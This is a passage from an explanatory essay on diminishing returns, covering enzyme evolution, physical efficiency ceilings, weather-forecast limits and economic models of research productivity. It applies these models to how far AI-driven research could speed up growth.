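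Trade-offs may limit enzymes as well. A faster enzyme may be less stable or act on the wrong molecules. A better enzyme may also be hard for evolution to find if it needs several changes that are useless or harmful on their own.

Weak selection explains the broad pattern best. It predicts that the enzymes a cell depends on most should be the fastest, and Bar-Even and colleagues found that enzymes of central metabolism are on average faster than those that make more specialised compounds. Weak selection doesn't explain why Rubisco, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide, is so slow. Plants depend on it heavily, yet each active site handles only a few molecules a second. Trade-offs are a likelier reason, because Rubisco also has to distinguish carbon dioxide from oxygen.

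The cause matters to an engineer who wants a better enzyme. If selection was weak, large gains may be available to a factory whose output depends on that one reaction. A trade-off is harder to overcome, though a factory may be able to accept a compromise that a living cell couldn't, such as an enzyme that works only in very pure chemicals.

### Local optima and the citrate eaters

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright compared evolution to a walk over a hilly landscape. Each location is a possible set of genes, and its height is the fitness of an organism with those genes. Mutations move a population to neighbouring locations, and selection favours moves uphill. On a smooth landscape with one hill, a population can reach the top from anywhere. A rugged landscape has many peaks, and a population can get stuck on a low one, called a local optimum, where any one mutation leads downhill.

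Suppose an organism has a fitness of 1. Mutation A reduces it to 0.95 and mutation B to 0.97, but together they raise it to 1.2. Selection removes each mutation when it appears alone. If each arises in one birth in a billion, both arise in the same birth once in a billion billion births.

Landscapes become rugged when a mutation helps in some genetic backgrounds and harms in others. Chou and colleagues describe many such reversals among five mutations in a single gene for antibiotic resistance, although that landscape still had only one peak. Khan found reversals to be rare among mutations spread across the genome. But Chou, Delaney and colleagues (2014) found them between genes, among helpful mutations that change the amounts of different enzymes (*Mapping the Fitness Landscape of Gene Expression Uncovers the Cause of Antagonism*). The mutations with the largest individual benefits interfered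 most with others.

One of Lenski's populations may be in a poor part of the fitness landscape. It was the least fit of the nine at generation 40,000, so diminishing returns alone would predict relatively fast improvement. But its fitness rose only 2.5% over the next 20,000 generations, the smallest gain of the nine. Lenski and colleagues infer that its earlier mutations left it with fewer or smaller improvements available.

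Another population evolved the ability to eat citrate, a chemical that has always been in the medium and helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't eat citrate when oxygen is present, but this population began to do so in 2003, after about 31,000 generations. Citrate was much more plentiful than glucose, and the flask became visibly cloudier with cells. None of the other eleven populations had acquired this ability by generation 60,000. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) attributed the change to historical contingency, meaning that it depended on mutations that had happened to occur earlier in that population.

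At first the bacteria used citrate inefficiently, because their metabolism had adapted to glucose, so the new food also created room for improvement. None of this appears in the power law, because the standard contests don't work for bacteria that eat citrate and the researchers excluded that population once it could do so. The curve describes how returns diminish while bacteria get better at living on glucose, but it can't be used to predict when a population will find something else to eat or how much it will gain.

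### How research differs from evolution

Improvement in Lenski's flasks slowed while effort stayed constant, with the same amount of food and roughly the same number of cell divisions each day. Research effort can grow, and as with Wright's law, steady growth in trials would turn the slowing curve into steady improvement. On the bacteria's power law, if the cumulative number of trials grew by 10% a year, performance would rise by 0.9% a year.

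This calculation assumes that more trials at once help as much as more time, and the bacteria are evidence against that. Three of the nine tested populations had developed faults in DNA repair that made their mutation rates about a hundred times higher. If this had the same effect as a hundred times as many generations, they would be about 55% fitter than the others under the power law. They were the three fittest, but a typical pair of the nine populations differed by only several per cent. The comparison is rough, because most of the extra mutations were useless or harmful and the faults appeared only after the experiment began.

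Part of the reason is that these bacteria don't exchange genes. When two helpful mutations arise in different cells, the cells' descendants compete, and one of the mutations is usually lost. Scientists, by contrast, can read each other's results and combine two discoveries in one design.

Researchers can also cross a fitness valley on purpose. An engineer may keep working on a prototype that performs worse than the existing product because she expects a later version to be better, whereas natural selection would eliminate the weaker variant. A company whose product has stopped improving can deliberately look for another way to meet the same need, without waiting 31,000 generations for the right series of mutations to occur by chance.

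Evolution has an advantage in the number of trials. According to slides from a 2017 talk by Lenski, each of his populations had billions of mutations. Every one was tested as the populations grew. Pharmaceutical companies choose their candidates far more carefully, but they can afford to test only a few in patients.

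## Physical ceilings on efficiency

Evolution has left most enzymes far below their physical limits, but engineers have brought several important machines close to theirs.

### Heat engines

A heat engine, such as a steam engine or a gas turbine, produces motion as heat flows from something hot to something cold. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the best possible efficiency depends only on the two temperatures. In modern terms,

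maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The rest of the heat ends up on the cold side, however good the engine.

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines using steam at about 100°C (373 K). If the surroundings are at 15°C (288 K), the ceiling on such an engine's efficiency is 1 − 288/373, or 23%. Newcomen's engine achieved about 0.5–1%. James Watt raised this to a few per cent, mainly by no longer cooling the cylinder at every stroke. Later engineers passed 23% by using much hotter steam, which raised the ceiling, and the best steam power stations of the late 20th century exceeded 40%.

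Today's most efficient plants burn gas in a turbine at about 1,600°C and use the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine with steam. Carnot's formula gives these combined-cycle plants a ceiling of 85%. The practical limit is lower because they take in much of their heat below the peak temperature. A Siemens plant in Bavaria reached 60.75%, according to *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011), compared with 58.5% for the previous generation of its turbine. Modern Power Systems reported 62.22% for a French plant in 2016, when its manufacturer, GE, was aiming for 65% by about 2020. The record verified in May 2024 was still only 64.2%, according to Kelsall's *Siemens’ large gas turbine breaks world record for combined cycle efficiency*.

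Efficiency has therefore risen roughly a hundredfold since Newcomen, but at today's temperatures it can rise by at most another third. Hotter gas would raise that ceiling only a little, to 87% at 2,000°C, and that temperature would severely strain the turbine blades.

### Light, solar cells and chips

| Process | Ceiling | Record | Improvement still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 85% at 1,600°C | 64.2% | 1.3 times |
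| White light from an LED | 250–370 lumens per watt | 303 in a laboratory | up to 1.2 times |
| Single-junction solar cell | 33.7% | 28.13% for silicon | 1.2 times |
| Silicon-perovskite tandem cell | 43% | 35.5% | 1.2 times |
| AI chip | about 290 trillion operations per joule | about 1.4 trillion (2023) | about 200 times |

The lumen measures light by how bright it looks to the human eye. A lamp that turned all its power into the shade of green that the eye sees best would give 683 lumens per watt. White light must include colours that the eye sees less well, so its ceiling is between about 250 and 370 lumens per watt, depending on how faithfully it has to show the colours of objects. Cree reported 303 from a laboratory LED in 2014. The best lamps in shops give a little over 200.

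A single-junction solar cell uses one light-absorbing material. Light with too little energy passes through it, and when light has more than enough, the surplus is lost as heat. These losses limit such cells to 33.7% efficiency, and silicon cells to about 29.4%. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi has reached 28.13% with silicon, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*.

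A tandem cell has a second material on top of the silicon, which absorbs high-energy light and lets the rest through. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) puts the ceiling for this design at 43%. The 35.5% record, set in July 2026, is already above the limit for any single-junction cell. Recent steps have been small, such as the rise from 34.6% to 34.85% reported in pv magazine's *Longi achieves 34.85% efficiency for two-terminal tandem perovskite solar cell*.

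For computing, Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Real chips need far more. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that a transistor needs ten to a hundred times the minimum to store a bit reliably. Even a very efficient 4-bit multiplication switches about 30 transistors, and the chip must also charge the wires between them, which probably uses more energy than the switching.

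Ho and his colleagues' central estimate is that conventional chips could become about 207 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction. Newer chips have already achieved some of that gain. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) cites a doubling of computing efficiency every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, but Ho's team puts the more recent doubling time at 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold gain takes about 21 years. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle escape Landauer's limit, but it would require substantially redesigning the circuits.

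### What perfect efficiency would save

Suppose energy makes up 5% of a factory's costs. If the factory doubles its energy efficiency, its energy bill halves and its total costs fall by 2.5%. A second doubling saves another 1.25% of the original costs, and a third saves about 0.6%. Even if energy were free, the factory would save only 5%.

In general, if a process accounts for a share s of total costs and can become at most h times as efficient, perfecting it saves

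s × (1 − 1/h)

The term in brackets is the headroom, the fraction of current use that engineers could still eliminate. A pump motor that is 90% efficient has a headroom of 10%. If the motor's electricity makes up 5% of a firm's costs, a perfect motor would cut the firm's costs by 0.5%.

Chips have much more room to improve, but their electricity is a small share of the cost. Ho and colleagues reported that an H100 sold for $30,000 in 2023, while five years of electricity to run it cost about $3,000. Electricity was about 9% of the combined cost, so even a 207-fold gain in efficiency would have cut that cost by only about 9%. If the chip cost only $3,000, electricity would make up half the total, and the price of electricity would increasingly determine how cheap computing could get. Efficiency is also worth more than the savings on electricity wherever a shortage of power prevents companies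 from building data centres.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. If energy is 5% of all costs and energy efficiency doubles over 20 years, the economy ends up about 2.6% more productive. This is a level effect, adding 0.13 percentage points a year to growth for those 20 years and nothing afterwards.

Small gains can still be very profitable for a single company. In Vietnam Investment Review's *GE’s HA gas turbines enable efficiency record*, a GE executive estimates that raising efficiency by 1% would save a 1,000-megawatt plant $50 million in fuel over ten years. He adds that a gain of this size usually takes about a decade to develop. Companies therefore have good reason to keep improving machines near their ceilings, even though the wider economy gains little.

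The formula assumes that people keep using a process for the same things and in the same amounts. If the process becomes so cheap that people use far more of it or find new uses for it, the benefit can be much larger than its original cost share.

### Weather forecasts and chaos

Weather forecasting has a different kind of limit because the weather is chaotic. Small errors in measuring its current state grow exponentially until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average. If errors double every two days, each extra day of useful forecast requires initial measurements that are 1.4 times as accurate. Ten extra days require 32 times the accuracy, and 20 extra days about 1,000 times. The length of a useful forecast therefore grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, just as the best result in many random searches grows with the logarithm of the number of draws.

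A six-day weather forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago, and forecasts have improved at about that rate since around 1980. Over the same period, weather services' supercomputers became millions of times faster. Better satellites and better ways of using their data also contributed to the improvement.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that each halving of the initial error extends a weather forecast by less than the one before. This is because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large storm systems, and then spread to the larger scales. If successive halvings add four days, two days, one day and so on, even perfect measurements would add only eight days in total. Many meteorologists put the limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day at about two weeks.

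Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the estimated two-week limit on useful weather forecasts to a 1966 study in which errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. They cite more recent work which finds that a tenfold cut in today's initial errors would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other simulations give limits of 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

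AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one time step to the next, instead of solving equations for air flow. They now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures of skill, with orders of magnitude less computation, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). Leading forecasting centres have started to use them.

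Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute much of this accuracy to training data that contain few small, fast features. The models learn the average effect of those features on large weather systems, but not how quickly errors in them grow. To test this, the team compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, an AI model, that predict 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead in each step. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for 2.0. Small errors also grew much faster in the 1-hour version, closer to the rate in physics-based models. The 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add its own error, so this comparison doesn't prove the explanation. But the same pattern appeared in a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, where the team could control which scales the AI's data included.

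AI weather models also struggle with extremes unlike anything in their training data, and their forecasts are less realistic in small features. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine of them for a simulated year and found that some became numerically unstable, some drifted away from a realistic climate and some stopped reproducing the seasons. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, get better long-range results by predicting only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. Their model beats a leading physics-based system on several measures five to six weeks ahead. This doesn't contradict Lorenz, because the model leaves out the details that chaos makes unpredictable.

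Vonich and Hakim challenge the limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state of forecasts by GraphCast, another AI model, until each forecast best matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. A subset of 61 forecasts with longer optimisation stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and retained some skill for 33. Each starting state contained only 1.6% as many adjustable numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to match, too few to make a good fit trivial.

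But nobody can use this method for a real forecast, because it requires data on the weather being predicted. The adjustments may also have corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting states into Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens the case further. They kept the starting states unchanged and instead fitted a small correction to GraphCast itself for each forecast. This cut errors over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting states. A close fit therefore can't show whether the measurements or the model caused the errors, or whether the method overfitted to one stretch of weather. Vonich and Hakim now acknowledge that possible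 overfitting makes their earlier 30-day interpretation less certain.

AI forecasts therefore take far less computing and are somewhat better, but there is no good evidence yet that AI has moved the two-week limit. That limit is less certain than Carnot's because it comes from simulations and simplified theory rather than a basic law.

### Do ceilings rule out a growth explosion?

Vinding (2021) argues in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that many important technologies have too little room left to improve for economic growth to become much faster. Electric motors and pumps are already about 90% efficient, and the best solar panels, which work under concentrated sunlight, exceed 40%, so none of them can improve by orders of magnitude. Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors that drove much recent progress, is close to its end, and the growth of supercomputers has slowed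 since about 2013. Vinding's *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* adds that people already send messages around the world at close to the speed of light, so nobody can repeat that advance.

Ceilings also matter more for explosive growth than for ordinary growth, because a fast-growing economy reaches them sooner. Vinding, in *The future of growth*, discusses ultimate limits on computation and energy use. A limit that would be 300 years away if energy use grew by 2.3% a year would be only 26 years away at 30% a year. However, energy use doesn't have to grow as fast as the economy. In Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), the physicist Tom Murphy puts world economic growth since 1950 at about 5% a year and growth in energy use at 2.9%, partly because of better efficiency. He doubts that this gap can last forever.

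One reader objected that Vinding had cherry-picked his examples, since other technologies are still far from their physical limits. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity, while real ones deliver about four. Crushing rock is only about 1% efficient, and a typical field converts about 0.1% of sunlight into food. Vinding replied that he hadn't meant his examples to represent all technologies.

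Some processes, such as crushing rock, still have room to become more efficient, but this doesn't by itself make fast growth more likely, because they often account for a small share of costs. If crushing rock used 2% of all electricity, and electricity were 3% of the economy's costs, making it perfectly efficient would save at most 0.06% of those costs. Many counterexamples of this kind therefore don't refute Vinding's conclusion about efficiency.

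However, the same arithmetic suggests that efficiency of this kind was never the main source of growth. US income per person is almost 20 times what it was 150 years ago. Eliminating an energy bill that is 5% of costs would raise output by about 5%. Energy and light took a larger share of spending in the past, so efficiency mattered more then, but most of the growth must have come from elsewhere. Large electric motors were already around 90% efficient by about 1900. Their greatest economic effects came later, when manufacturers redesigned factories around them and people bought washing machines and refrigerators.

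These new functions and methods started far from their own ceilings, and whatever AI helps people invent could too. AI could also reduce the labour needed to make existing products. Labour receives about 60% of US income, and no law of physics sets a minimum number of working hours for making a car. Vinding's examples of motors and solar panels have little bearing on that much larger share.

Lighting is a good test of both views because its record is long. A tallow candle gives about 0.1 lumens per watt. Edison's early bulbs gave two or three, later tungsten bulbs about 15, and fluorescent tubes up to about 100. LEDs now exceed 200, about 2,000 times as much as the candle. No single method could have achieved this. Tungsten bulbs stopped improving because a hotter filament gives more light per watt but burns out sooner. The first white LEDs, in the 1990s, gave only about 5 lumens per watt,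 less than the bulbs they later replaced. An engineer in 1950 who considered only how much tungsten bulbs could still improve would have badly underestimated how efficient lighting would become.

But this series of new methods can't continue for much longer. The ceiling of 250–370 lumens per watt comes from the human eye and the conservation of energy, so it applies to every possible lamp. Vinding is right that lighting has almost no efficiency left to gain, and even free light would save a modern household very little. Further benefits have to come from new functions. LEDs already light phone screens, and lasers send internet traffic through optical fibres, but lumens per watt is a poor measure of what those uses are worth.

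The history of lighting therefore supports Vinding's view of how far an existing function can improve, but not of how far the economy can grow. It also gives no reason to expect new methods to arrive quickly. Edison's bulb went on sale around 1880, and incandescent bulbs were still the usual household lamp in 2000.

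## Why new ideas take more and more research

When an old method nears its limit, further progress depends on finding a new one. Far more people now do research than in the 1930s, yet US productivity grows no faster than it did then.

### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

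Research productivity is percentage growth per researcher. If 1,000 researchers improve a product by 5% a year, and 10,000 researchers later achieve the same 5%, research productivity has fallen tenfold.

For the US economy as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in technology by growth in total factor productivity (TFP). It measures research effort by dividing spending on R&D and other intellectual property, such as software and films, by the average earnings of male graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity, or TFP growth per researcher, has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two of the fall. The rest comes from the increase in researchers, which has kept growth going but hasn't raised it.

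The best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by 6.8% a year. It has fallen by about 5% a year for the yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of a sample of publicly traded firms, by an average of 10% a year, though Bloom and colleagues consider the firm data weaker.

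"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses both figures for the whole economy and studies of chips, crops and medicine because each addresses a different objection. Even if research productivity falls for every existing product, inventors might keep growth easy by moving on to new ones, from steam to electricity to semiconductors. The figures for the whole economy count against that. But a fall in the aggregate figures could also occur because researchers now work on more products, with no decline for any one of them. The studies of chips, crops and medicine are evidence against this explanation.

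### The semi-endogenous model

Growth theorists usually explain these trends with an idea production function, a rule for how much new technology a given amount of research produces:

yearly increase in A = c × R^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones. If it is negative, the easy discoveries have already been made, leaving harder ones, as in many of the random searches described earlier.

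Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is exactly 1, A drops out of the right-hand side, and a constant number of researchers produces constant growth for ever. The economist Paul Romer assumed this in an influential 1990 model. If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves, so a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. At φ = 0.5, for example, each researcher adds more to technology every year in absolute terms, but these additions grow more slowly than the total, so the growth rate still falls.

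For growth to stay steady, the top of the fraction must grow as fast as the bottom. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the bottom at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of A = λ/(1 − φ) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/(1 − φ) is r, the returns to research. If r is one third, research effort has to grow by 3% a year for technology to keep growing by 1% a year.

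Economists call this model semi-endogenous because research drives growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on something outside the model, usually population growth. The share of people who work in research can't rise past 100%, so research effort eventually grows only as fast as the population. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, calculate that with population growth of 1% a year and λ = 1, long-run income growth would be 2% a year if φ is 0.5, but only 0.33% if φ is −2. A government that doubles research spending raises the level of income, perhaps by a lot, but doesn't change these long-run rates.

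If φ is very low, growth may be uneven. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which some knowledge becomes obsolete every period. When the stock of knowledge is unusually large, new discoveries can become so difficult that they no longer replace what is lost. The stock then shrinks, discoveries become easier again, and the economy can alternate between high and low innovation. The paper describes the parameter values behind its more complicated cycles as a theoretical stress test, so this is more a possibility in the model than a forecast.

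### A thousandfold rise in research

Suppose λ is 1 and φ is −2, so r is one third. Research effort has been growing by 3% a year and technology by 1%. AI then multiplies research effort by 1,000 overnight, after which effort keeps growing by 3% a year.

| Years after the jump | Technology compared with no jump | Growth over the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 216% |
| 1 | 3.1 times | 26% |
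| 10 | 6.4 times | 3.8% |
| 30 | 8.4 times | 1.7% |
| 100 | 9.8 times | 1.1% |

A one-time thousandfold increase in research effort eventually makes technology ten times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, because 10 is the cube root of 1,000, but growth then falls back to 1% a year. This is a level effect, and about half of it arrives within a few years. To raise growth permanently from 1% to 2%, research effort would have to keep growing by 6% a year instead of 3%.

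The explosive first year also shows that the model leaves out the minimum time some experiments take. With λ = 1, a thousand laboratories learn in a day what one laboratory learns in a thousand days, but in reality adding laboratories cannot make a five-year trial finish sooner.

### How large r is

The value of r depends on how fast research productivity falls relative to how fast the technology improves. With λ = 1, research productivity falls at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of technology. For chips, a fall of 6.8% a year accompanied growth in density of about 35% a year, which makes 1 − φ about 0.19 and r about 5. For the US economy, a similar fall accompanied much slower growth. Ekerdt and Wu report that the aggregate figures of Bloom's team imply a φ of about −2.1, which makes r about 0.32. A lasting 1% rise in research effort would then eventually raise chip density by about 5%, but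 TFP by only about a third of a percent.

This difference partly answers an objection in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, which calls exponential growth an odd baseline. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 33 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds 33 million times as many transistors as the first. Even if it takes 25 times as many researchers, each adds over a million times as many transistors as a researcher did then, so by that measure chip research has become far more productive. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might refer to exponential growth instead of ideas. But people usually measure changes in living standards in percentages, and the question for AI is how much research it takes to raise living standards by another few per cent.

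The estimates of φ that Ekerdt and Wu list range from −19 to 0.88. With λ = 1, these give values of r of 0.05 and about 8. The highest estimate comes from a natural experiment, the arrival in Germany of people expelled from elsewhere after the Second World War. Most of the others come from long-run national trends in research and growth, so they depend on the assumption that nothing else held growth down.

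### The burden of knowledge

In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the recipe model) proposed one reason for falling research productivity. As knowledge accumulates, each new generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or specialising and working in larger teams. In patent records, he found that inventors had become older at their first patent and that research teams had grown.

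Starting original work later and working in larger teams both reduce output per researcher. In an invented example, a scientist who retires at 65 starts original work at 32 instead of 25, which makes her productive career 18% shorter. If each invention also takes a team of four instead of two, the combined effect is a 59% fall in inventions per researcher, or a factor of about 2.4. These changes are quite large, but they would explain far less than the 41-fold fall in research productivity for the US economy. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, point out that Jones connected the burden of knowledge to national growth only in a model, not in data.

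AI could avoid much of the burden of knowledge. Each generation of people has to learn a field again, while a company can train a model once and copy it. A single model can also draw on several specialities that would otherwise need a team. If the burden of knowledge is a large part of why research productivity fell, returns would diminish more slowly for AI researchers than they have for people. If the main cause is that the easier discoveries have already been made, AI researchers would face the same problem as people.

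### Are researchers less able than they used to be?

Ekerdt and Wu argue that research productivity fell partly because of a change in who does research. The number of US researchers grew more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the most able people were already in research, this expansion would have brought in less able ones.

Ekerdt and Wu infer research ability from pay, because nobody measures it directly. In surveys of American graduates, people who left research for other work earned less than the researchers who stayed, and people who moved into research earned more than the non-researchers who didn't. Researchers close to leaving therefore seem less able than the average researcher, while non-researchers close to moving in seem more able than the average non-researcher. Researchers' earnings also became more spread out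 after 1960, as one would expect if the people entering research became more mixed in ability. Ekerdt and Wu use these facts and a model of career choice to estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The main cause was the expansion of college education.

Dividing research spending by average graduate pay, as Bloom's team does, doesn't correct for a fall in average ability. Average pay would fall too, so the result would still measure the number of researchers rather than their combined ability.

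A halving of researchers' ability explains only a factor of two in the eightfold fall in research productivity between the 1960s and the 2000s, but it makes a big difference to r. Ekerdt and Wu's data for 1960–2017 imply a φ of −0.8, and so an r of 0.56, before any correction. Correcting for the change in ability makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which corresponds to an r of about 1.03. This is because ability stops falling when the share of people in research stops rising, whereas a low φ slows growth for ever.

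This result depends on how well pay reflects research ability, which is doubtful for scientists who accept lower salaries for interesting work. A more direct test, in the 2026 appendix to Ekerdt and Wu's paper, supports it. The test compares patents granted in the same year to inventors from different generations. Patents by inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than patents by those who started in the 1980s. But Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the same pattern would appear if later inventors had more to learn, so the burden of knowledge could explain part of the gap.

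If new ideas take more research because researchers have become less able, that is encouraging for AI-driven growth, because every copy of a good AI researcher is as able as the first.

### Ideas or growth?

A second group of critics objects to using growth figures at all to infer how hard ideas are to find. The online essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* compares this to seeing a vehicle burn more and more fuel for the same acceleration and concluding that speed itself makes further speed harder to gain. A steeper road would also make the vehicle burn more fuel for the same acceleration.

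Fort and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities. They matched US patents to Census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021, a period in which R&D spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. Using patents as a measure of ideas, they examined how research leads to ideas separately from how ideas lead to growth.

They found no general decline in the first step. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose, and so did two measures that allow for patent quality. Firms that increased their R&D by 10% obtained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more by the 2010s. Only two of 18 tests showed a clear downward trend in patents among firms with the same research inputs. Patents per dollar did fall among publicly traded firms, but those firms' share of US patents dropped from 63% to 55% over the period.

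The second step didn't weaken either. In 1977–82, when one firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth that firms had in common, regardless of their patents, declined from the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suspect that ideas now spread less between firms, but they haven't tested this. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests instead that ideas have become harder to sell.

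Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms keep many inventions secret, and because changes in the law or in company strategy can increase the number of patents without an increase in invention. The steady link between patents and growth makes a collapse in patent quality unlikely. But the estimates are correlations, and a firm with a promising new product may increase its R&D, patents and sales at the same time.

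Fort's team also disagrees with Bloom's team less than the titles suggest, because the two groups define research productivity differently. For example, a country might start with 100 ideas and 10 researchers, who find two new ideas a year, and later have 1,000 ideas and 100 researchers, who find 20 a year. Fort's team measures ideas per researcher, which hasn't changed. Bloom's team measures growth per researcher, which has fallen tenfold because ten times as many people produce the same 2% growth. Both results are correct, and r is 1 in this example.

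Fort and colleagues don't estimate r, but their results can be used to approximate it. If the number of new patents grows as fast as research spending over the long run, the stock of patented ideas eventually does too, and r for ideas is at least 1. For output, r may be much lower. Their latest figures associate each extra percentage point of growth in patents with 0.37 points of growth in sales per worker. Multiplying this by an r of 1 for ideas gives an r for output of about 0.37, close to the one third from national data. This calculation is rough, since it applies a correlation between firms to a whole economy and leaves out any benefit that one firm's patents bring to others. But it shows that ideas can be as easy to find as ever while extra research raises output only slowly.

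*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, where study co-author Nathan Goldschlag works, applies the findings to AI. It argues that millions of AI researchers might not produce a productivity boom if a shortage of ideas isn't what holds growth back. It names slower diffusion of ideas, slower growth of the workforce, and lobbying by large firms as possible obstacles. On this reading, a higher r for ideas is less encouraging than it looks, because AI's ideas would face the same obstacles as everyone else's.

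### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, accept that ideas get harder to find, but argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could still fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Growth has been slow and steady under diminishing returns because research effort has increased by only a few per cent a year. Training a scientist takes decades, but a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips to run the copy. If research effort grows fast enough, technology can advance quickly even though each further step takes more work.

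The model above can be used to calculate how much research it would take to fit a century of progress into ten years. A century of progress here means 100 years of TFP growth at 1% a year, which makes technology 2.7 times as advanced. With λ = 1, the level of technology depends only on the total amount of research done so far, however it is spread over time. If r is one third, a century of progress takes about 636 times as much research as the economy does this year. At its normal growth rate of 3% a year, research effort adds up to that total in 100 years. To reach it in ten, effort must average about 64 times today's level. If effort grows steadily from today's level, it has to increase by about 80% a year and end the decade about 380 times as high.

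The other estimates of r make the task easier:

| Basis for r (with λ = 1) | r | Eventual gain from 1,000 times the research | Average research effort for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, US economy | 0.32 | 9 times | 68 times today's |
| Ekerdt and Wu, before correcting for ability | 0.56 | 46 times | 28 times today's |
| Ekerdt and Wu, after correcting for ability | 1.03 | about 1,200 times | 17 times today's |

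The eventual gain is extremely sensitive to r, but the effort needed for one fast century varies by only a factor of four. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument therefore doesn't depend on an optimistic view of how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

By Ekerdt and Wu's count, the United States has a little over two million researchers, so 64 times today's research effort would take the equivalent of about 140 million people. The Economic Innovation Group describes Amodei's vision of a "country of geniuses" as involving millions of AI agents. To reach that total, each agent would have to do the work of dozens of human researchers, including the parts of research that AI can't yet do.

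The difficulty of working in parallel matters more. Suppose λ is 0.5 and φ is −0.5, so that r is still one third. Doubling the number of researchers then raises the pace of discovery by only 41%. Making a century's progress in a decade takes about 540 times today's research effort, compared with 64 times if λ is 1. With a thousandfold increase in effort, the same progress takes a little over seven years, compared with less than eight months if λ is 1. Two economies with the same r can therefore reach the same level of technology at very different speeds. Most of the evidence on research productivity comes from decades of slow growth in effort, so we can learn little from it about λ during a sudden surge.

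With r at one third and λ at 1, a second century's worth of progress would take 20 times as much research as the first. If research effort stayed at 64 times today's level, that would take about 200 years. To achieve it in a second decade, effort would have to average nearly 1,300 times today's level. Human population growth couldn't supply that, so the extra effort would have to come from more computers and better AI, which would depend partly on technology developed during the first decade.

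## Why the slowest task limits the gain from the rest

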